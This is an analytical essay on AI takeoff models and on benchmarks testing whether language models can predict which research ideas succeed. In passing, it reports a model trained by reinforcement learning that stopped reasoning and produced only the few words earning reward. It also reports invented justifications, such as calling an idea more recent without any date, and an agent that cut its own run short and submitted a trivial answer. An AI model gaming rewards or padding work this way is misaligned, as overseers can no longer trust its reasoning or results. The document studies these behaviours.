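In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine labor and compute with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a shortage of compute slows progress but never sets a hard ceiling. Their model has no separate variable for taste. When an AI becomes more capable, they ask how many extra copies of the old AI would have sped up research by the same amount, and they add those copies to the labor supply.

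With the AI Futures Project's median settings, doubling the number of copies makes research only about 23% faster, because copies get in one another's way and share the same compute. An improvement in judgment that made research ten times faster would therefore be equivalent to having roughly 2,000 times as many copies. In principle, one can express even a very large improvement in judgment as a number of parallel workers, though the project considers this a much less natural unit than taste.

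The result depends on how many extra copies of a model a gain in capability is worth. The forecasters estimated this from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, not from research taste. They concluded that doubling the efficiency of training is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. If judgment improves research much more than those proxies suggest, their forecast is too slow.

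Unlike the AI Futures Model, Davidson and Houlden's model starts from data on AI research itself. Their central parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

In computer vision, r has been about 1.4. They raise this to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2 because, in their scenario, compute stops growing, researchers can't discover tricks that only work on larger hardware, and the easy improvements run out. They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

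The two models treat judgment differently, but their conditions for acceleration have the same form. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(0.30 − 0.25), where 0.30 reflects the benefit of better AI labor and 0.25 the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The corresponding exponent in the AI Futures Model is 0.248 − 0.315. The models measure software in different units, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but both exponents are close to zero. A small change in either model's assumptions can therefore switch its takeoff between accelerating and decelerating.

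Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They find about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will fit at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they will fit in ten. By their rough calculation, the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast is also about 20%.

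### Models with no separate judgment

Two other models have no variable for taste at all. The first is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation would affect the whole economy. In it, the growth rate of software efficiency is

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is total spending on software research, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the returns to spending more. The constant θ sets how productive the spending is.

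*GATE* uses total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. It suggests a lower λ for anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck. Better taste would produce more progress for the same money, which amounts to a higher θ, a multiplier on the whole process. But *GATE* keeps θ constant however capable the AI becomes. The model can therefore represent AI increasing research funding by making the economy richer, but not AI choosing better experiments.

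Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is a deliberately cautious simplification of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa treats the early stages of research taste as part of the planning that coding requires, and ignores the later, superhuman stages. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, but labor has less weight, so multiplying effective labor by ten would make research only about 1.2 to 2.2 times faster.

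Even so, in the median simulation AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Progress can be this fast without superhuman taste because compute keeps growing and AI takes over more of the tasks. Kwa adds that such taste could make the later takeoff faster than the model predicts.

### How far labor can replace compute

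In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI research needs both insight and experiments. If the two are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until the company runs short of compute. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between them in AI research, so they use 0.7, a figure from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. With an elasticity that low, they conclude, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

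In this argument, good judgment is part of insight, so it is subject to the same limit as any other kind of labor. With equal weights on labor and compute, as in the table above, that limit would be a little under six times today's pace.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labor by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, so they can't show what happens when workers become far more intelligent.

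Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Davidson calculates that values from −1 to −0.15 would limit AI research to between 2 and about 100 times its present speed. He also considers any limit below 10 times implausible, given how much a huge supply of excellent researchers could do to shrink experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early. He guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could stop it later. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low limit, and nobody has run an experiment that would rule one out.

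The formula is symmetrical, so it also limits the gains from adding compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, it implies that today's researchers could make progress at most about six times faster with unlimited compute. Anyone who finds that too low has a reason to doubt the formula's limit on the gains from adding labor as well.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that computing power does not set a strict limit, but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers grew over the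 same period and may have partly made up for the decline in large experiments.

Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. He puts the chance that one happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

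Their first version treats compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted towards it so strongly that the two look like substitutes. Their second version treats the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily replace those experiments with people. The estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

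The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The first estimate also depends heavily on how they calculate compute prices. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

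Whitfill and Wu also find that when the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, a software explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

That result does not necessarily rule out a taste-only singularity, even though the AI Futures Model has a median elasticity of 0.87 and makes no such assumption about ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat all labor, including AI researchers, as being of the same quality. They mention that careful selection of experiments could help labor replace compute, but their formula can only represent this through the elasticity. When taste multiplies the whole process, progress can accelerate even if the elasticity is zero, as long as taste improves quickly enough. A better estimate of the elasticity would therefore show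 how much extra labor can achieve with fixed compute, but not how much more an AI with better judgment could learn from each experiment.

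## Choosing the better of two published research ideas

One part of that judgment is telling which of two ideas will work better. This is fairly easy to test because conference papers contain thousands of such comparisons. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used them to build the first benchmark for the task. A model reads summaries of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules), and predicts which did better on a given set of tests. The summaries leave out all experimental results.

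The best system picked the winner in 77% of pairs. The underlying model scored about 52% before training on the task, and a panel of human experts did no better than chance on a smaller sample. Some of the system's accuracy probably comes from regularities in what researchers publish. If it all came from research taste, a laboratory could already rely on such a system to decide which experiments to run first.

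### Turning papers into a test

Wen and colleagues collected ideas and results from conference papers, and people then checked every test pair and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The most common error was treating higher scores as better on a measure where lower is better, which reverses the winner. Other pairs contained numbers that were not in the paper, or gave the name of a measure as the name of a test. Some comparisons were unfair because a paper had included a method only to show the best or worst possible score.

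The test set has 1,585 pairs, a number unchanged in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, and the training set has another 6,000. All the test pairs come from papers published after June 2024, the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model at the center of the system. The relevant date is when a paper first appeared online, since conference papers often circulate as preprints for months before the conference.

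An agent searches for related papers, and GPT-4.1 reads what it finds and chooses between the two ideas. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for this task by training it further on the 6,000 pairs with their correct answers.

Searching for papers could undermine the cut-off, because an agent could find the result in a recent paper. But off-the-shelf models with the same search tool, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, did no better than guessing, so they evidently weren't finding the answers through search.

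With 1,585 pairs, the 77% has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The margin is somewhat wider if many pairs share a paper, because those pairs are not independent.

### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts and compared their predictions with the system's on 45 pairs of ideas from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The experts' majority answer was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

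Chance can shift scores a lot in samples this small. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for these scores and for those from a later test on unpublished ideas.

| Predictor and sample | Pairs right | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority, NLP sample | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Trained system, NLP sample | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |

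The system scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the experts. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about −5 to +36 points. Both answered the same pairs, so the interval could be narrower if they tended to get the same ones wrong. The system was probably better on this kind of question, but a difference of seven pairs is too small to tell by how much.

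The best expert in each topic scored 60%, only two pairs behind the system. This is weak evidence that some people have the skill, because picking the best performer afterwards inflates the score. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the highest scorer will get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%. The 60% score could therefore have occurred even if nobody in the group could predict anything.

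The experts may also have shared a bias. Wen and colleagues found that people tended to favor the more recent idea. If most of a panel shares that bias, the majority will be wrong whenever it favors the worse idea, however many people vote.

The 45 pairs also seem to have been harder than the rest. If the system's true accuracy on them had been 77%, it would have gotten 29 or fewer right only about 4% of the time. The experts might have done better on the full test set, so the fair comparison for their 48.9% is the system's 64.4% on the same pairs, not its 77% on the full set.

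A researcher choosing experiments also has more information than two summaries. They know the code, have seen the last ten runs and have often tried something similar. AI 2027 compares its AI researchers with the best people at a leading company, who have that knowledge, and this is a much higher standard than the system beat here.

### Ideas that nobody had published

A better test uses ideas whose results no model could have read. Wen and colleagues took 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half from NLP experts and half from an AI agent. Researchers had already carried out these ideas for Si, Hashimoto and Yang's *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), taking about 103 hours for each. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. Wen and colleagues dropped the ties, and the system was right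 on 21 of the remaining 33 pairs.

Random guessing would get at least 21 of 33 right about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish on its own that the system can judge unpublished ideas. The system also has to beat a rule that always picks the same side, either the new idea or the baseline. If 60% of the new ideas lost to their baselines, for example, always picking the baseline would score 60%.

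The score of 63.6% is lower than the 77% on published pairs, and there are at least three possible reasons. The gap could be luck, since the interval for the 33 pairs reaches 78%. The system may also do worse on NLP, since all the unpublished ideas concern prompting and it scored almost exactly the same on its 45 published NLP pairs. Or published pairs may contain a clue that these 33 lack.

### The new method usually wins

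Researchers rarely publish a method that loses to the baselines in their own paper. Because of this publication bias, a predictor could do well just by recognizing which of two ideas is the paper's own proposal.

Suppose that 80% of pairs compare a paper's own method with a baseline, and that the paper's own method wins in 90% of those pairs. A predictor that always picked the paper's own method, and guessed on the other 20% of pairs, would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% without evaluating the ideas themselves. It would be useless in a laboratory, where every idea in the queue is a new proposal and most fail.

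Publication bias could also explain why training helped so much. An untrained model asked which idea is more effective has no reason to pick the one that looks like the paper's own proposal. Training on 6,000 examples in which the new proposal usually wins could teach it to do so.

Wen and colleagues tested for many shortcuts the system might have used. In one test, they added the name of a prestigious laboratory to the summaries of losing ideas to see whether the system would change its choice, and its accuracy held up. They also report that, unlike the experts, the system was robust to how recent an idea was. This last check is the most relevant, because a paper's own method is normally the newer of the two ideas.

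They then searched for shortcuts they had not thought of. They repeatedly showed a language model a few ideas the system had preferred and a few it had rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. This produced 500 hypotheses, such as that the system prefers ideas aimed at a specific task. For each hypothesis, they split the test pairs by whether the winning idea had the feature. A system that chose only by this feature would get every pair right where the winning idea had it and every other pair wrong. They kept the 289 hypotheses that divided the pairs reasonably evenly.

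On average, the system scored 81.3% where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser, so it isn't blindly following any one of these features. But for 34 of the 289 features, accuracy where the feature pointed to the loser fell below 62%, the level at which Wen and colleagues flagged a possible bias. The flagged features include being more complex and being more specialized. Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the system does not exploit idea complexity. That is a little stronger than this result supports, although they did not flag a preference for mathematically complex ideas.

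Some of these preferences may be sound, because a method designed for a particular task often beats a general one. But a new proposal also tends to seem more specialized, elaborate and novel than a standard baseline. Testing one feature at a time can't rule out that the system combines several weak clues into a good guess about which idea is new. Wen and colleagues accept that the system may still rely on misleading features.

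A more direct test would score the system only on pairs where the paper's own method lost or where both ideas were baselines. If accuracy stayed near 77% on those pairs, publication bias could not explain it.

The answer matters even more for another use that Wen and colleagues propose, training an idea-generating model with the predictor's scores as its reward. The generator will learn to write whatever the predictor scores highly, so if the predictor overrates elaborate, specialized proposals, the generator will produce them whether or not they work.

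### Asking twice

A second study draws its pairs from leaderboards instead of from comparisons within a paper. In *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, Mule and colleagues (2026) used PapersWithCode, a now-defunct website that ranked published methods by their scores on standard tests. They built 11,488 pairs, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Both ideas in a pair can be new methods proposed by their papers, so recognizing a baseline helps less.

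They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters (internal weights). Reported accuracy rose from about 30% before training to 77.1% after, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The 30% score is well below the 50% expected from guessing because of the scoring rule.

Language models often favor an idea because of where it appears in the question. To account for this, Mule and colleagues ask about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and count the answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea both times. A model that always picks the first idea would score 50% if each response were scored separately, but scores 0% under this rule. A model that guesses at random each time must guess right twice, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A model that chooses at random but keeps the same choice when the order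 is reversed still scores 50%.

It is possible to convert the strict score back into ordinary pairwise accuracy. When a model changes its pick after the swap, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so each such pair is worth half a point under the ordinary rule:

pairwise accuracy = strict score + ½ × share of pairs on which the answer changes.

The next table applies this formula to the test results. The last column is the one to compare with 50% for guessing.

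| Model | Strict score | Pairs with a stable answer | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 20.1% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3, trained | 77.1% | 94% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 30.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, trained | 56.5% | 70% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 40.7% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 89% | 67% |

The headline rise from 30% to 77% combines results from two models. Llama starts at 30% and reaches 56.5%, while Qwen3 starts at 20% and reaches 77%. Much of the improvement comes from learning to ignore the order in which the two ideas appear, as expected, because the training data included every pair in both orders. On the ordinary measure, Qwen3 gains 24 percentage points instead of 57, which is still a large gain and leaves an 8-billion-parameter model well ahead of GPT-5.

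The rule also affects how to interpret untrained GPT-4.1's score of roughly 52%. Under strict scoring, a model could score 52% by giving a stable answer on 80% of pairs and being right on 65% of those. Its pairwise accuracy would then be 62%, which is weak but above chance.

### What else the leaderboards reward

Later leaderboard entries are usually better because people tend to publish when they beat the existing record. The newer idea won in 964 of the 1,738 test questions (869 pairs in two orders), the older one won in 370, and both came from the same year in 404. Someone who knew only the dates could score about 67% by always choosing the newer idea and guessing when the years matched. That is six percentage points more than GPT-5 scored under the strict rule.

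The models aren't given the dates, but they can often infer them from the techniques described. The trained Qwen3 scored 85% when the newer idea won and 70% when the older one did. It clearly favours newer ideas, but it also uses other information, since always picking the newer idea would score 0% on the second group. On ideas from the same year, where dates can't help, it scored 65%. That is probably the fairest estimate of how well it would do in a laboratory, where the ideas all date from about the same time.

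Mule and colleagues argue that a model should learn to prefer newer ideas because this preference reflects real scientific progress. This is reasonable for predicting leaderboards, but it won't help a team choose between two optimizers that its members thought of at the same time.

They also checked whether length and wording affected the models' choices. The best-scoring version of Qwen3 showed no significant preference for longer descriptions, although versions they trained to reason before answering did. Rewording the winning idea made no significant difference to any version. These checks make it unlikely that the models rely on superficial features of the text, but they don't address whether the models favor ideas backed by more computing power. Many of the leaderboards, such as those for writing short Python programs or answering common-sense questions, rank whole language models, whose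 scores depend on their size and training data as well as on the ideas in them. A laboratory usually wants to know which idea is better on equal compute.

The pairs are also easier than many real choices. Mule and colleagues measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. They kept only pairs with gaps close to one, two or three standard deviations, and excluded any below 0.8. The trained Qwen3 scored 71% on the one-deviation pairs and about 85% on the wider ones, so it would presumably do worse on near ties. Misjudging a near tie does a team little harm, but many of the improvements that laboratories test are small.

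GPT-5 showed no such pattern. It scored 62% on the one-deviation pairs and 56% on the three-deviation pairs. The drop may be due to chance, since only 91 pairs were three deviations apart, but a predictor with some ability to judge how well ideas work should score higher on pairs with large gaps.

### Prompting against training

Both studies found that asking a general-purpose model for its opinion works much worse than training a model on past results. Mule and colleagues tried several ways to improve GPT-5's score without training it. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the strict score from 57.7% to 61.1%. Showing it three solved examples first made almost no difference, and at high effort the score fell slightly to 60.4%. Asking Llama to reason step by step lowered its score from 30% to 27%.

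Training on a few thousand graded pairs helped far more. AI 2027 raises the worry that a company might struggle to find correct answers for training an AI's research taste. For the narrow skill of ranking two described ideas, other people's published experiments already supply thousands of such answers, so no new experiments are needed. But o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may predict better without special training.

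Qwen3 scored highest, at 77%, when Mule and colleagues trained it to name the better idea without explaining why. When they trained it on examples of written reasoning, it scored 37.5%. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, raised its score to about 71%. One version trained with reinforcement learning from the start scored 73%, but partway through training it stopped reasoning and produced just the few words that earned the reward. Another gave shallow justifications, for example that an idea was more recent, when the description gave no date.

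So the models seem to have learned to recognize promising ideas without being able to explain what makes them promising. A team can still use such a predictor to decide which experiments to run first. But the predictor is little help with other parts of taste, such as designing a better version of the experiment, where understanding why an idea is promising matters more than predicting whether it is.

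### How far the trained skill travels

A laboratory's next ideas will differ from the published ones, so it matters how well a trained predictor performs on unfamiliar material. In one encouraging result, Mule and colleagues ran their models on the test set from Wen and colleagues, which has a different design, and the best version of Qwen3 scored 67.5% without a search tool. Untrained GPT-4.1 with search had scored 51.4%. The skill therefore carries over from leaderboards to comparisons within papers, though the system trained on such comparisons did better, at 77%.

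The trained models did less well in other fields. Mule and colleagues had trained them mostly on language tasks, and built a second test from leaderboards outside NLP with entries from 2024 onwards. Before training, Qwen3's strict score on this test was at most 13%. Afterwards, the version trained only on examples of written reasoning scored 29%, and the other five scored between 41% and 49%. GPT-5's best score was 46%, so training brought most versions of this small model about level with GPT-5, but they no longer had a clear lead.

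This second test also offers the best protection against memorized answers. Alibaba has not published a knowledge cut-off for Qwen3, and the leaderboards were public for years. Training can teach a model to apply knowledge it already had, which weakens Mule and colleagues' argument that memory can't explain the main result because the untrained models did so badly. On the 52 pairs in which every paper dates from 2025 or later, the best version of Qwen3 got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25. The 95% interval for Qwen3's score runs from 44% to 70%, so we would need a much larger set of recent pairs to tell whether training gives a real advantage on new work.

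Mule and colleagues also had the models rank all the ideas on each leaderboard with at least three entries by comparing every pair. On the language tasks, the version of Qwen3 that scored 77% ranked the true winner first 45% of the time. The best version did so 51% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 35% to 38% of the time. A team with enough compute for only one run would have missed the best idea about half the time, even using the best of these predictors.

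To decide which runs to skip, a team also needs to know when to trust a prediction. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Training improved Qwen3's score from 0.25 to 0.17, but its stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. If it gives an idea a 10% chance of beating the current method, the real chance could easily be 25%, and a team that skipped every such run would discard more good ideas than it expected.

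## Predicting how much a new experiment will change the result

A team deciding whether to use a week of compute on an idea needs to know roughly how much the idea will improve the result, as well as whether it beats another idea. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested five recent models on the first question, which is harder. Each model read a working program and a proposed change, then predicted the score the changed program would get. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had no special training, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

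Bansal and colleagues produced the results themselves by running AI-proposed ideas, so the models could not have read them in a paper. But the tasks are old public competitions, and people have been posting solutions for years, so the models probably knew a lot about which tricks tend to work on them.

### Building the test

The eight tasks come from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past competitions on the data-science website Kaggle. They include predicting taxi fares in New York, spotting toxic comments and identifying dog breeds from photographs. Each task starts with a program that would place near the middle of the competition's leaderboard, so the score has room to rise or fall.

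A model proposes four changes to this program, then two changes to each of the four new programs, for a total of 12 ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this on all eight tasks, which gave 288 ideas. Each model implemented its own ideas, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, and analyzed the other 269.

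Half of the ideas came from a prompt to propose a change that would make the score worse. The change had to be something a competent researcher might propose in good faith, without deliberate bugs or absurd settings, and the proposal could not hint at the expected result.

The three proposers, along with two other models, Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted the new scores. They saw the task, the complete code, its current score, the idea and the lines that had changed. They did not see records of earlier experiments on the task, although such records can improve predictions.

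Bansal and colleagues divide each change by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on the same task, so that they can compare tasks with different metrics, such as dollar error on taxi fares and a classification score. They also flip signs where necessary so that a positive value is always an improvement.

Predicting how much a result will change is a harder test than predicting the result itself. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of final scores on 17 MLE-bench tasks. A simple rule that guessed a typical score for each task, without reading the program, came within 5% of the actual score 55% of the time.

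### How close the predictions came

The main measure is R², the share of the variation in the real changes that a straight-line fit to the predicted changes explains. The table gives both R² and the correlation between predicted and real changes, of which R² is the square.

| Model | R² | Correlation with outcomes | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
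| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

If the changes followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 75%. That is close to the 77% Wen and colleagues got from a specially trained system, and above the 67% GPT-5 scored on leaderboard pairs without special training. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, and in this one the models could read the code. Still, the best general-purpose models now seem to have a fair amount of this skill without training on past results.

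Even with an R² of 0.49, Opus 5.5's predictions leave a lot of uncertainty. When correctly scaled, they reduce the typical error from 1σ, the error without any prediction, to √(1 − 0.49)σ, or about 0.71σ. If the scaled prediction for an idea is a loss of 0.5σ and the errors follow a bell curve, the idea still has about a 24% chance of improving the score.

Two models predicted the wrong direction of change for one of the dog-breed ideas. The program fits a simple classifier to 2,048 features of each photograph, copies the classifier's weights into the last layer of a neural network, and then trains the network further. Asked for a change that would worsen the score, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the classifier's regularization (a penalty that keeps its weights small) ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ and Kimi K3 predicted that it would worsen by 0.17σ,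 but it improved by 1.00σ.

The classifier only supplies a starting point, and smaller initial weights may have left the network freer to learn. The improvement could also be partly luck, since Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Luck matters even more for the many ideas that moved the score by less than 0.25σ, because the direction of such a small change may depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model predicts the direction more accurately when those ideas are left out.

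Accuracy also varies a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² is 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's is 0.81 on one task with tabular data and 0.02 on identifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, chance explains some of this variation, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.39 is too large for chance alone to explain. The two image tasks were the hardest for the best model.

With so few ideas, a single large change can also strongly affect a task's R². In the competition Random Acts of Pizza, programs predict whether a request for free pizza on Reddit succeeded. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. A known giver usually means somebody sent a pizza, so the column nearly gives away the answer. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a loss of 0.54σ.

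That one idea accounts for about a fifth of the variation on its task. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted what the column would do, but spotting a leaked answer is a different skill from judging whether a new optimizer will work.

### What improves the predictions

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The gain clearly exceeds the noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly does for Opus 5.5. R² barely changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

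The same three models did worse when they saw the description of an idea without the code. Adding a summary of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Opus 5.5's total gain from the description alone to the fullest prompt exceeds it. Since coding now takes little effort, a laboratory could reasonably have its agents write the code before asking for predictions.

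Bansal and colleagues also checked whether an idea's result depends on which model implements it, since nobody could predict much from a description if it did. They had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement the same 66 ideas on three tasks. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas, and 25 of those pairs had identical scores. Most of the other eight pairs involved a vague idea, such as adding extra data without saying which data, or a run that went wrong. In one kind of failed run, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial answer.

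Models did not favor their own ideas either. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, its predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01σ higher than the other models' predictions for them (95% interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ). This is reassuring for a laboratory whose AI both proposes and ranks experiments. But the test only compares models with one another, so it would not detect all five overrating the same kind of idea. Shared blind spots like that could still hold back the many identical AI researchers in AI 2027.

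### Ideas designed to fail

A laboratory's list of candidate experiments consists of ideas that somebody expected to work. Half of the ideas in this test were supposed to fail, which probably makes the models look better than they would on such a list.

The requests often worked. When the prompt asked for an improvement, Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%. When it asked for a worse score, 15% of the ideas from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra raised it anyway, as did 27% of Kimi K3's.

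A predictor told only which of the two prompts produced each idea could predict a gain for every idea meant to help and a loss for every idea meant to hurt. If we average the six figures and count any idea that didn't raise the score as a loss, this predictor would get the direction right about 74% of the time. That is better than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra, and only eight percentage points below Opus 5.5.

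The real predictors didn't know which prompt had produced an idea, so they had to work out whether it was a bad one. Recognizing bad ideas is part of research taste, but it is easier to tell a good idea from one its proposer expected to fail than to choose between two ideas that both looked promising.

The mixture affects R² in the same way. Suppose the sincere ideas change the score by +0.5 on average and the others by −0.5, and results within each group have a variance of 1. Suppose also that a model distinguishes the two groups but explains only 30% of the variance within each. The difference between the groups adds 0.25 to the total variance, and the model explains all of it. Its R² on the whole set is then (0.30 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.44, compared with 0.30 on the sincere ideas alone.

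These numbers are made up, so they don't show how large the effect is here. Bansal and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone can calculate R² for the sincere half. With roughly 135 ideas, that estimate would be less precise, but it would be closer to what a laboratory needs.

The test is also easier than improving a leading laboratory's training methods, because it starts from a mediocre program with many obvious improvements left, while the laboratory has already made most of them. The runs are tiny compared with training a language model, so the results don't show whether models can predict which small-scale gains will hold at larger scale.

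### Large predicted gains are overestimates

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was 2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. This describes the data correctly, but a team that has to choose knows only the prediction and must estimate the real change from it. When the models predicted a large change, the real change was smaller than predicted on average.

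To see why, let P be the predicted change and A the actual one. Bansal and colleagues fit a line that gives the average prediction for each actual change. Its slope is

b = cov(P, A) / var(A),

where var is the variance (the standard deviation squared) and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. The line that a team needs gives the average actual change for each prediction, and its slope is

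c = cov(P, A) / var(P).

Multiplying the two slopes gives

b × c = cov(P, A)² / (var(P) × var(A)) = R²,

so c = R² / b.

A predictor is calibrated if its predictions are right on average, so ideas with a predicted gain of 1σ gain 1σ on average. For such a predictor, c = 1, so b = R². Even a calibrated model with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49 on Bansal and colleagues' chart, and would seem to underestimate large changes by about half.

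This happens because an unusually large gain is usually due partly to something nobody could foresee. Suppose half of the variance in the results is foreseeable. For ideas that gained 2σ, on average only 1σ of the gain comes from the foreseeable part, so even the best possible forecast for them would average 1σ.

The observed slopes are all higher than R², so the predictions are too extreme.

| Model | Slope on the chart (b) | Slope if calibrated (R²) | Average real change for each 1σ predicted (c) |
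|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62σ |

If Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 2σ, a team should expect about 1.6σ. The same applies to losses, so the ideas that look worst are on average somewhat less bad than predicted. If the 269 ideas were independent, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's slope of 0.80 would run from about 0.70 to 0.90. The real interval is probably a bit wider because ideas in the same tree build on shared code. These estimates also assume that one straight line fits both small and large predictions.

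Random variation between training runs makes the models appear to underestimate changes more than they do. It increases var(A), which lowers b and R² in the same proportion and leaves c unchanged. If this noise made up 10% of the variance in the results, Opus 5.5's slope without it would be 0.68 instead of 0.61, and its R² would be 0.54 instead of 0.49. So noise may explain part of the apparent underestimation, but it can't explain why large predictions overshoot.

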